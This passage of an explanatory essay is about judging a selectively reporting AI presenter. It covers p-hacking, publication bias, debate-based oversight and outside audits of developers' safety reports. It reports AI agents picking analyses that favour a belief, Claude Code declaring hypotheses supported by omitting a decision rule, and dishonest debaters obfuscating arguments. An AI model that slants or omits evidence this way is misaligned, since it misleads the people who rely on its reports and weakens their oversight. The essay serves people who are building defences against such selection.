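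Testing is the usual alternative, but tests seldom catch a failure that happens once in a million uses. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) showed that heuristic estimates can do better, at least for simple networks with random weights. Their program starts with a statistical summary of the possible inputs, including averages, correlations and some more complicated relationships. It then works out from the weights how each layer changes that summary, without running any input through the network. It treats most relationships beyond a chosen level of complexity as zero, which extends the presumption of independence.

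For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the best versions had between a tenth and a hundredth of the mean squared error of random sampling for the same amount of computation. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The result most relevant to safety is about rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 random tests, the program estimated the probability of events that happen roughly once in 570,000 cases to within about 30 per cent. That many random tests would usually find no such event. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on several other random problems, including counting the solutions to random logic puzzles.

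In all of these problems the weights or numbers were random, so nobody had arranged them to defeat the estimate. Training, by contrast, repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to make its output look good, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points out that this may include fooling the people who judge it. ARC is therefore willing to learn about the world from samples, since the world has not adapted to the test, but wants to analyse the model without relying on them. Wu and colleagues list both trained networks and deliberately misleading ones as open problems, and think that solving them will probably require access to the process that produced the weights.

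ARC plans to watch a network during training, record each piece of structure as it forms, and give these records to the estimator as arguments. Most cryptographers believe that someone could scramble a finished program so thoroughly that studying its code would reveal nothing beyond what it outputs. A checker who receives only the finished network might therefore never find the structure that matters. The plan also needs the checker to control the records, because a presenter who decided which pieces of structure to report would again be choosing which terms to prove.

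No heuristic estimator yet resists cherry-picked arguments in general. ARC now describes such an estimator as a goal, and calls many of its ideas about how to find and communicate structure half-baked. Paul Christiano, who returned to lead the group in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that he thinks a good explanation very likely exists for whatever a network does. He thinks there is less than a 50 per cent chance that finding one is not much harder than training the network. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI that is broadly better than people makes its work obsolete.

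## Statistics and lists of true facts: estimate what selection is worth

Suppose the AI reports that, in a ward trial, nurses made significantly fewer dosing errors with the new pump. At the 5 per cent level, "significantly" means that if the pump made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large at most one time in twenty. That figure is right if there was only one trial, but if the AI had several to choose from, each extra trial gave it another chance of a lucky result.

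### The arithmetic of picking the best result

If the pump makes no difference, twenty independent trials have a 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, chance of producing no significant result. The other 64 per cent of the time, the AI has at least one to show. We can calculate the value of such a result with the odds formula from earlier, assuming that each trial has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement and that the AI shows one significant result whenever it has one.

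| Trials run | Chance of a result to show if the pump makes no difference | Chance if the improvement is real | What the result multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% | 16 |
| 5 | 23% | over 99.9% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 64% | almost 100% | 1.6 |
| 100 | 99.4% | almost 100% | 1.01 |

The engineer reads the same trial report in every row. If she also learns that it was the only success in twenty trials, she has strong evidence against the pump, because a real improvement should have shown up in about sixteen of them.

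If she learns only that there were twenty trials, she can still correct for the selection by demanding a stronger result. The usual correction divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of trials, which gives 0.25 per cent. Twenty trials of a useless pump have at most a 5 per cent chance of producing a result that strong, even if the trials are not independent. Twenty trials of a pump that is really better would almost certainly produce one. A result that passes this stricter test therefore multiplies the odds that the pump is better by about 20, slightly more than an ordinary significant result from a single trial.

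Selection inflates scores as well. If 27 equally good systems take the same test and their chance errors follow a bell curve, the highest score will on average be about two standard errors above that system's true level, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance error. The exaggeration grows slowly, to about 2.5 standard errors for a hundred systems and 3.2 for a thousand, so a checker who knows only roughly how many systems were tested can correct for it fairly well.

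### Antidepressants in the regulator's files and in the journals

Drug trials offer a rare chance to compare selected results with the full set. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to report all its relevant trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whatever the results. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues searched the medical journals for each of the 74 trials, with 12,564 patients in total, in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants.

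The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent. According to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, all but one of those 38 appeared in journals. Results from 23 trials never appeared, and most of the published trials that the FDA had not considered positive looked positive in print. A doctor who read all 51 published trials would have thought 94 per cent of them were positive.

The journals also exaggerated how well the drugs worked. Researchers measure a drug's effect by the gap in improvement between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, divided by how much patients' scores typically vary. This measure averaged 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's files, so selective reporting had inflated the effect by about a third. The drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data, which included every trial, so selective reporting had not created the effect.

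A careful reader of the journals could not have worked this out. A common check, the funnel plot, plots each trial's result against its size. If small, disappointing trials are missing, the plot should look lopsided. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no lopsidedness in the published results for any of the 12 drugs, although the FDA's data gave effects 10 to 41 per cent smaller than the published ones, depending on the drug.

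*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four newer drugs, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive. They reported seven of the 15 unsuccessful trials (47 per cent) as unsuccessful, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. The average effect was 0.29 in the journals and 0.24 in the FDA's files, an exaggeration half as large as for the older drugs.

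The drugs varied widely around the average. For two of the four, the journal results matched the FDA's. For vilazodone, the journals contained the two successful trials and none of the five unsuccessful ones, and the apparent effect was 0.28 instead of 0.16. Two failed trials of desvenlafaxine were published only as a combined analysis. It found a significant benefit, but it did not handle dropouts as originally planned. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the planned method, the benefit was no longer significant.

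The gap between the journals and the FDA disappears if one counts only the doses the FDA clearly approved. But the FDA approved those doses because they had done well in trials, so this comparison leaves out most of the failures a company might have wanted to hide.

### A propagandist who shares only real results

The tobacco industry used selection deliberately. In December 1953, as evidence grew that smoking causes cancer, the heads of six American tobacco companies agreed to counter it with other scientific research. Their research committee promoted independent studies whose results suited the industry, and sent a pamphlet about them to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers. It also paid for new studies and published those with favorable results.

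Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a computer model to find out how much selection could achieve without any fraud. In the model, an old treatment works half the time and a new one works slightly more often, say 55 per cent of the time. Scientists don't know whether the new treatment is slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour it keep testing it and share their results, and everyone updates by Bayes' theorem. Policy makers start out sceptical of the new treatment and run no tests themselves. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who passes on every result that makes the new treatment look worse. In many runs, the policy makers became almost certain that the new treatment was worse, even though the scientists had become almost certain that it was better.

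The propagandist needs studies that came out wrong by chance, which are more common when studies and effects are small. If a treatment works 55 per cent of the time, about 26 per cent of ten-patient studies will record success in fewer than half their patients. That share falls to 13 per cent with a hundred patients and to less than 0.1 per cent with a thousand. Policy makers do better when they listen to more scientists. But if each policy maker still listens to only a few, they often do worse as the number of scientists grows, because the propagandist has more misleading results to pass on. A long scientific debate can have the same effect.

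A propagandist who pays for studies does best by making them as small as possible. If a new treatment works for about 55% of patients, one study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour it. Splitting the same patients into 1,000 single-patient studies would produce about 450 failures, and the propagandist could publish only those to make the treatment look as if it never worked.

Weatherall and colleagues describe the policy makers as updating rationally on all the evidence they have, but the policy makers treat the propagandist's results as an ordinary sample. Suppose scientists ran twenty studies of a new treatment, with ten patients each. The propagandist shows the five in which the treatment did worse, each with four successes. Taken at face value, these results put the odds at about 7 to 1 that the treatment is worse. A policy maker who knows that there were twenty studies, and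 that the propagandist shows every unfavorable one, can infer that the other fifteen had at least five successes each. The odds are then about 53 to 1 that the treatment is better.

Selection can also mislead without a propagandist. In another version of the model, a journalist tries to be fair by reporting one result for each side in every round. The policy makers then accept the truth more slowly, because the reports hide how much more often the results favour one side.

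### Choosing the test instead of the results

A presenter who must report everything it finds can still influence the decision by choosing what to investigate. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) imagines a prosecutor in this position. The judge knows that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. She acquits everyone if the investigation reveals nothing, and convicts 30 per cent if it always reveals the truth.

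The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates all of the guilty and three-sevenths of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. An incriminating result therefore means a 50 per cent chance of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts 60 defendants. She knows exactly what he did and why, and her probabilities are correct.

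The investigation doesn't help her, though, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without it. She could do better by announcing in advance that she will convict only if guilt is at least 90 per cent likely. The prosecutor's best test would then incriminate only about three innocent defendants in every 100 cases, and she would reach the right verdict in about 97.

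An AI that reports every pump trial in full could exploit the same weakness by proposing a trial that a mediocre pump would often pass. So the engineer needs to ask whether any results are missing and how often a pump no better than the old one would have produced the same result. It also helps her to set a demanding standard before the AI designs the trial.

### One published score and 27 private ones

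AI developers face a similar temptation when they test their own products. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that scores models by having users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Developers could see a variant's score privately and didn't have to publish it.

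To show that luck alone could raise a score, they submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, the company that runs the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was statistical noise. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the best score gains from noise. The margins were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was roughly 10. If 27 equally good variants had margins like that, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

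The two sides disagreed more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in one place and 50 points for twenty in another. Arena objected that the result depended on how much the variants were assumed to differ, and put the gain from selection at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. Arena's figure fits the simple arithmetic, since more votes mean smaller errors. If the variants really differ in quality, part of any larger gain is a real improvement, because the developer has found its best model. The critics, like Arena, had an interest in the dispute, since several of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

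Collecting new votes after the developer has chosen a variant corrects for luck, because a variant that won by luck is no more likely than the others to be lucky again. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a policy last updated in April 2026, developers may still test several private variants, but a score counts as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after the public release. If the final score combines 3,000 old votes with 9,000 new ones, about a quarter of the exaggeration remains. Dropping the old votes would remove it completely. New votes don't help if the developer picked a variant because it suits the site's voters, since they will keep favoring it and other people may not.

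### AI agents that search for an analysis

A presenter can also get many results from one set of data by analysing it in different ways. Researchers decide which people to include, how to measure the outcome and what to adjust for, and several choices are often reasonable. Trying different analyses until one gives the wanted result is called p-hacking. It used to take a statistician weeks, but an AI agent can now do it in minutes.

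Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave each agent one of two opposing beliefs about a question, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any of them to seek a particular answer. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same data, even after the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real connection with immigration.

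Agents introduced bias both by trying more of the methods that favoured their belief and by reporting an analysis that favoured it more than their average one did. Reviewing the reports didn't reveal this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86 per cent of them, and a majority of a panel of human experts found none in 78 per cent of a smaller sample. The reviewers may well have been right, since choosing a reasonable method for its result doesn't make the method unreasonable. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

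*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same immigration question and found something different. Giving agents a belief changed their methods but not their average estimates or conclusions. But with an explicit instruction to look for supporting results, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90 per cent of runs, up from 10 per cent, although its estimates hardly changed. It did so by leaving out the rule that was supposed to turn estimates into a verdict. The two studies used different models and set-ups, so it isn't clear whether newer agents are less biased or whether having to pick one analysis out of 100 brings out the bias.

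Agents have also shown weak standards when nobody prompted them towards an answer. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), four agents looked for a way to predict financial returns in simulated data. When the returns were unpredictable, all four had a higher rate of false alarms than a conventional statistical test. One sentence asking for a 5 per cent significance level reduced the false alarms of three of them, but they also missed more real patterns.

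In everyday use, the pressure often comes from the user. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helped staff compare versions of a product. In some sessions, the agent recommended dropping the days with unfavourable readings. One user asked it to find valid reasons for removing a date that kept the result from being significant.

In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave a model fixed statistics, varied only the instructions, and had another model judge the answers. When a well-designed study had found no effect, asking for the strongest positive case changed the tone but never the factual conclusion. Asking for brutal criticism of a real effect led the model to cast unjustified doubt on it in 97 per cent of answers. An AI trying to sell one pump might therefore do more damage by reviewing the evidence for a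 rival pump than by reviewing the evidence for its own. When the statistics included a failed check, the model reported the facts correctly under every instruction, which is a good reason to insist that such checks appear in the data it receives.

### Pricing a selected result

The engineer can start by listing what the AI could have run or shown, preferably before she looks at its results. For a single ward trial, three ways of counting errors, four rules for excluding patients and five time periods already give 60 analyses.

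She can also have other agents carry out a large sample of the possible analyses. Miao and colleagues did this for the immigration question, at a cost of about $100, and kept 4,392 analyses that passed review. They then defined an m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result t is among them:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result of t or lower) and (share with a result of t or higher)

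A low m-value means that few reasonable analyses give such an extreme answer. One human team reported an effect 12.2 standard errors below zero, which chance could hardly explain even after millions of attempts, yet the result had an m-value of 0.03. Correcting for the number of tests accounts for luck, but an unusual method can give an extreme answer however much data there is. An m-value can also mislead, because the unusual analysis is sometimes the right one and the agents may all share a mistake. A low m-value is best used as a reason to ask why the presenter chose that method.

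Next, she asks the AI how many trials and analyses there were. It could lie, but a false count is easier to catch than an omission. Rerunning the reported analysis wouldn't tell her how many others there were. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a rerun may well give the same result even if someone picked that analysis because of its result.

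With the count, she can calculate how much the missing results could change the overdose rate. Suppose the AI reports four overdoses in 2,000 infusions, a rate of 0.2 per cent, and the pumps' own counters show 2,010 infusions. Even if all ten missing infusions were overdoses, the rate would be 0.7 per cent. If the old pumps' rate was 1 per cent, she can accept that the new pumps did better in this trial without asking why ten infusions are missing. If the counters show 2,500 infusions, the rate could be as high as 20 per cent, and she can learn very little from the report. When an event is rare, even a few missing records could contain more cases than all the reported ones.

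Averages usually have no such firm limit, but she can work out how bad the missing results would have to be. Suppose six trials of equal size show an average of four fewer errors per 1,000 infusions, and she learns that there were ten trials. If the other four found no difference, the average improvement falls to 2.4. To cancel the improvement, they would need to show an average of six more errors per 1,000. She then reconsiders her decision using both figures. If the pump is worth buying at 2.4, then before rejecting it she needs a reason to suspect that the missing trials found more errors with the pump.

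If the AI won't give a count, she can estimate it from what each attempt costs. A result with a one in 10,000 chance of arising by luck would still be significant after correcting for 500 attempts. If each attempt needed a new hospital trial, the result is strong, because nobody could hide 500 trials. But Miao and colleagues paid about 1.6 cents per analysis, so 500 reanalyses of existing data would cost $8. An AI with a motive could easily have run far more than that, so the result should hardly change her mind.

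There is no useful limit on the effect of selection when attempts are easy to repeat and leave no record outside the presenter's control, or when the evidence is a list of facts with no common scale. Enough true material can then seem to support almost any conclusion, as with the ten thousand coin flips in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*. It is safest to keep roughly the belief one had before and wait for better evidence.

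The forty facts about the pump are therefore almost worthless as evidence. If the AI chose them from 4,000 records, even a pump with 2 per cent favourable records would have had 80 to choose from. Suppose instead that the engineer could confirm there were only 45 independent records. A good pump, whose records each had a 90 per cent chance of being favourable, would have at least forty favourable ones about 70 per cent of the time. A mediocre pump, whose records each had a 50 per cent chance, would have that many less than once in a million times. The same list would then be almost conclusive evidence that she was looking at the good pump.

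## Obtaining what the presenter left out

The forty facts about the pump became strong evidence once the engineer knew that only 45 records existed, because hardly any unfavourable ones could be missing. She will seldom have such a count, but she can often arrange things so that any unfavourable fact would probably reach her.

Suppose the AI's case for the pump is sound unless a defeater exists, and that an existing defeater would reach her with probability s. Hearing of none then multiplies the odds that none exists by

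1 / (1 − s)

Let s be the chance that she would hear of a defeater if there were one. If the AI is her only source and would never mention a defeater, s is zero and she learns nothing from its silence. If s is 90 per cent, silence multiplies the odds that there is no defeater by 10, and at 99 per cent by 100. She can raise s by finding an opponent for the AI, by making it commit to a test before the results are known, or by imposing a duty to disclose, but each requires her to trust something new.

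### Opponents who want different answers

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, the economists Milgrom and Roberts (1985) asked when a decision maker can rely on information from people with a stake in the decision. In their model, these people can withhold facts but can't lie, because they have to prove whatever they report.

A sceptical buyer may need to hear from only one seller to learn the truth. Suppose a seller proves that its pump had "fewer than ten faults" last year. The buyer assumes nine, the worst number that fits. A seller whose pump had three faults therefore does better to prove the exact number. Only a seller with nine faults gains nothing by being precise, and in that case the buyer's assumption is correct. This works only if she knows which facts to ask about and which way the seller wants to sway her. The engineer could assume the worst about a fault count,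 but it never occurred to her to ask who ran the pumps during the trials, so she would infer nothing if the AI left that out.

An opponent can protect a less sceptical buyer by supplying the facts a presenter left out. Suppose a hospital takes every proven fact at face value and, after hearing from two manufacturers, is about to buy the worse pump. The maker of the better pump wants the sale and can prove facts that would change the hospital's decision, so it will present them. The hospital can settle on the worse pump only if nobody who could prove the relevant facts wants it to buy the better one.

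Competition can easily fail to expose a damaging fact because both sides want to hide it. If two competing pumps use the same faulty sensor, the right decision may be to buy neither, but each maker may prefer losing this contract to telling every hospital about the sensor. Competition also fails when the opponent doesn't know the damaging fact. A rival would gladly publicise overdoses on the pump that the AI recommends, but the pump's maker holds the logs.

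These failures are hard to notice because neither side raises the subject. The engineer's best clue is an obvious question they leave out. She could ask both of them about it, as well as a third party who isn't selling a pump.

### AI debate as a search for defeaters

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two systems argue for different answers, a person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. Each system therefore has an incentive to look for defeaters, facts that undo the other's argument, and point them out.

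For example, the AI tells the engineer that forty trials of the pump went well. Its opponent replies that the manufacturer's staff ran the pumps. The AI says that this happened in only three trials, and the opponent names a fourth. The engineer can settle this by checking the staff rota for that trial. A debate also lets each side answer the other's defeaters. If one debater had quoted Mrs Grabit's claim that her son was abroad, the other could have pointed out that she is a compulsive liar.

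Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that, in theory, debate greatly extends what a judge with little time can decide. A judge who hears from one untrusted source can confirm answers that have short proofs. If she hears from two perfect debaters, she could also determine who would win a long board game under perfect play. There are far more lines of play than she could examine, but if the debaters play the game against each other and each makes its best moves, she only has to look at the final position.

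"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which every piece of evidence was true. A program acting as judge had learned to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and was right 59.4 per cent of the time. When two other programs took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge's accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent, so the two opposed selections were more informative than a random sample.

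Most later experiments compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. Researchers usually have the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues had people answer questions about stories that only the debaters or the adviser could read. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. If both answers start out equally likely, the odds that the judge's verdict is right are about 5 to 1 after a debate and 3 to 1 after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the errors in consultancy arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

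Two studies in 2024 replaced the human debaters with AI. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 per cent without help to 88 per cent, and that of weaker AI judges from 48 to 76 per cent. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. In consultancy, where the judge hears from a single adviser, more persuasive advisers made the judges less accurate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that judges agreed more often with a stronger adviser. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task they tried. But debate was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't.

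Newer experiments mostly support debate for human judges. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people who assessed claims about COVID-19 became 6.9 per cent more accurate after a debate and 1.3 per cent less accurate after a consultancy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. Their accuracy stayed near chance with a single adviser, going from 51.25 to 48.75 per cent, while debate helped them correct mistakes.

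Debate had mixed effects on AI judges in the same study. In one comparison, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.85 to 90.40 per cent but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.26 to 78.95, although the drop could have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more favourable to debate as a way for weaker models to grade stronger ones. It also cites tests by Joshua Engels and colleagues, in which debate worked better than three other oversight games but became less effective as the system being overseen grew stronger. When that system was 400 rating points ahead, a gap at which a chess player wins about ten games for each loss, oversight by debate succeeded 51.7 per cent of the time.

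Consultancy may look worse in these experiments than it would in practice, because few real advisers are wrong half the time. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) avoids this problem by having a model argue for the right answer in one run and the wrong answer in another, then comparing how well it does in each. This approximates what a checker needs to know, which is how much more often a presenter would convince her of something true than of something false.

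A more serious limitation is that the debaters in many of these experiments had read the same text. If a sentence in the story ruled out the wrong answer, the honest debater could find and quote it. But the opposing AI in the engineer's case may never have seen the manufacturer's logs, and if it hasn't, skill at debating won't reveal what they contain.

She can test an opponent before relying on it. A colleague could prepare sixty arguments, each with a known defeater somewhere in the documents, and count how many the opponent finds. If it finds 57, s is about 95 per cent for defeaters of that kind, and its silence about the pump would multiply the odds by about 20. She would still have to trust that the opponent tried as hard in the real debate as in the test, and that the real defeater resembled the planted ones. Two copies of one model may miss the same defeaters, so an opponent from another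 developer is safer.

### When neither side can find the flaw

Debate can also fail when both sides have all the facts. A dishonest debater can break an argument into so many difficult parts that its opponent can't find the wrong one, even though it knows there is one. The AI researcher Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it came up in debates between people.

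Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to illustrate this problem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose n is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims that n is prime. She divides its possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can run the Miller–Rabin test and learn that n is composite, so he knows that one of her ten claims is false. But to find out which, he would have to factor n, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers of this size. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides it into ten smaller ones. By the time the ranges are small enough for the judge to check, Bob has almost certainly picked one without a factor, and he loses.

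A similar argument about the pump might be a risk estimate that combines thousands of small judgements about parts, wards and staff. An opponent might be sure from the pump's record that the estimate is too low but unable to say which judgement is wrong.

Their reply, prover–estimator debate, doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, states how probable he thinks each part is. Alice then chooses a part where she thinks his figure is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that part until it reaches something a person can judge directly. If Alice named the right direction, she gains the amount by which Bob's figure was off, and if she named the wrong one, she loses that amount.

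Suppose Alice's ten ranges are equally likely to contain the one factor she needs to hide. Bob says so, which means giving each of her ten claims a 90 per cent chance of being true. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she can only pick a range and say that Bob was too doubtful about it. Nine times out of ten she is right and gains 0.1, and once in ten she loses 0.9. Her average gain is

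0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she knew where the factor was, she could gain by pointing out that Bob was too confident about that range, but doing so would expose the flaw in her own argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that whatever strategy Alice uses, a Bob with comparable computing power can keep her average gain from false claims very small. To show that an honest Alice wins, they need two further assumptions. She must be able to answer every part of her own argument, and the argument must be stable, so that small doubts about the parts don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each part has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small.

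In their example, two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong before they lost their majority, so ρ is 4. A conclusion that needs all of ten claims to be true has a ρ of 10, as in Suppes's bound on uncertain premises. The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This is reasonable for a case built from many uncertain facts, but not for a thousand-step proof, which the checker can verify with a kernel instead.

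In deeper debates, the guarantee weakens and Bob may need far more computation. An honest Alice is guaranteed an average score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, that is 1 in 4,096. Bob's errors have to be smaller still, or the scores won't separate honest debaters from dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove an upper limit on his computation that grows with the inverse square of the error he is allowed, which here contributes a factor of at least about 17 million. He may need much less in practice.

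The result is also about averages over many questions, so Alice could still win on a few of them with a false claim. Anyone relying on it has to trust that training produced a Bob as good as the theorem allows, and that people judge the final small questions correctly. If the assumptions failed for an honest Alice, developers would see her average score fall below the guaranteed level during training. An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three of the authors found and fixed the error.

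The engineer can use this idea without relying on the theorem. Besides asking an opponent for objections, she can ask it to estimate how likely each part of the AI's case is to be true. If the opponent finds no specific flaw but gives many of the parts a low probability, she still has a reason to be less confident.

### Committing before the results are known

Readers don't need to look for omissions afterwards if the presenter never had the chance to make them. In a registered report, scientists submit their question and method to a journal before they collect the data. If reviewers approve, the journal agrees to publish the paper whatever the results. The scientists then can't choose an analysis for its result without departing from a plan that readers can see.

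In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96 per cent found support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44 per cent of the registered reports. The higher figure is hard to explain without selection. Even if every hypothesis had been true, studies with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect would have supported only about 80 per cent of them.

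Selection may not account for the whole gap. Scientists chose whether to register, and may have done so more often when they doubted the hypothesis. More than half of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, perhaps because someone suspected the original result was wrong. But even the new hypotheses tested in registered reports were supported only half the time.

A registered trial would restore much of the value that the engineer loses to selection, but only if the AI hasn't already seen the results. An AI with access to existing data could easily try hundreds of analyses, find one that supports its case, and then register it as its plan. She should ask for a plan before anyone collects the data, or keep the data herself until the AI has submitted one. She has to trust the date on the plan and whoever records the results.

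The AI could also register twenty small trials and report only the successful one. If the register were public and she looked up every trial of the pump, she would find nineteen plans without results. Anyone who compared the plan with the final paper would also see a change of method. Invented data would go undetected unless somebody audited the original records.

Registration also does not stop the AI from proposing a trial that a mediocre pump would pass. The registered plan covers only that trial, so if a nurse at another hospital reported an overdose last month, the plan would not require the AI to mention it.

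### A duty to state the adverse facts

Courts normally leave it to each side to find the weaknesses in the other's case. But in an ex parte proceeding, a judge has to decide after hearing from only one side, for example when someone asks for an emergency order before the other side can attend.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(d) covers proceedings where only one side appears. In the version published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch, the lawyer must tell the court every material fact they know that would help it make an informed decision, "whether or not the facts are adverse". A legal commentary, *IV. Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, explains that the judge would otherwise depend entirely on that lawyer, because no opponent is there to point out contrary facts.

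Advocates generally don't have to present facts that hurt their clients, so the duty to disclose such facts is an exception. In the North Carolina State Bar's *98 formal ethics opinion 1*, a lawyer preparing for a disability hearing had asked the client's doctor for a letter, and the doctor wrote that the client was not disabled. The bar decided that the lawyer did not have to give the letter to the judge, partly because the judge at such a hearing has the authority to investigate independently.

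The engineer is like a judge in an ex parte hearing, because nobody is arguing against the pump. But unlike a lawyer in such a hearing, the AI has no duty to disclose unfavorable facts unless the hospital or the law imposes one. She could instruct it to list every fact it knows that counts against its recommendation. This takes little effort, and earlier experiments suggest that models often include inconvenient facts anyway. It also makes an omission easier to judge afterwards, because she will have asked for those facts explicitly.

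A duty to disclose covers only what the presenter knows and considers material. If the lawyer in North Carolina had never written to the doctor, there would have been no letter to disclose, and a manufacturer that doesn't investigate complaints can honestly report that it knows of no serious faults. The rule can also fail without the judge noticing, because the failure usually comes to light only when the absent party later supplies the missing fact.

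With access to some of the records, the engineer could draw 50 adverse incidents at random from the pumps' own memory and check whether the AI's list includes them. If it includes all 50, she can be 95 per cent confident that the AI has left out fewer than 6 per cent of the recorded incidents. She would learn much more from one missing overdose than from a missing minor alarm, so she should examine what is missing as well as count it. This check would not catch incidents that the pumps never recorded.

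### Outside assessors of AI developers' safety arguments

AI developers choose which evidence to include when they publish arguments that their own systems are safe, so their readers face the engineer's problem on a larger scale. In 2026, several developers began letting outside assessors see some of the omitted evidence.

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed part of a report that Anthropic wrote in February 2026. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the report did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly framed, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of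 public reports of such automation supported that conclusion. A reader who had only Anthropic's report would therefore have lacked good grounds for believing its conclusion, even though it was true.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Six people can use company laptops, offices and internal tools, and staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

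METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much can still be missing. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and the assessment says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

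Access revealed at least one important omission. Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence was consistent with the central estimate, but it omitted how close that estimate was to 2 and how uncertain Anthropic was.

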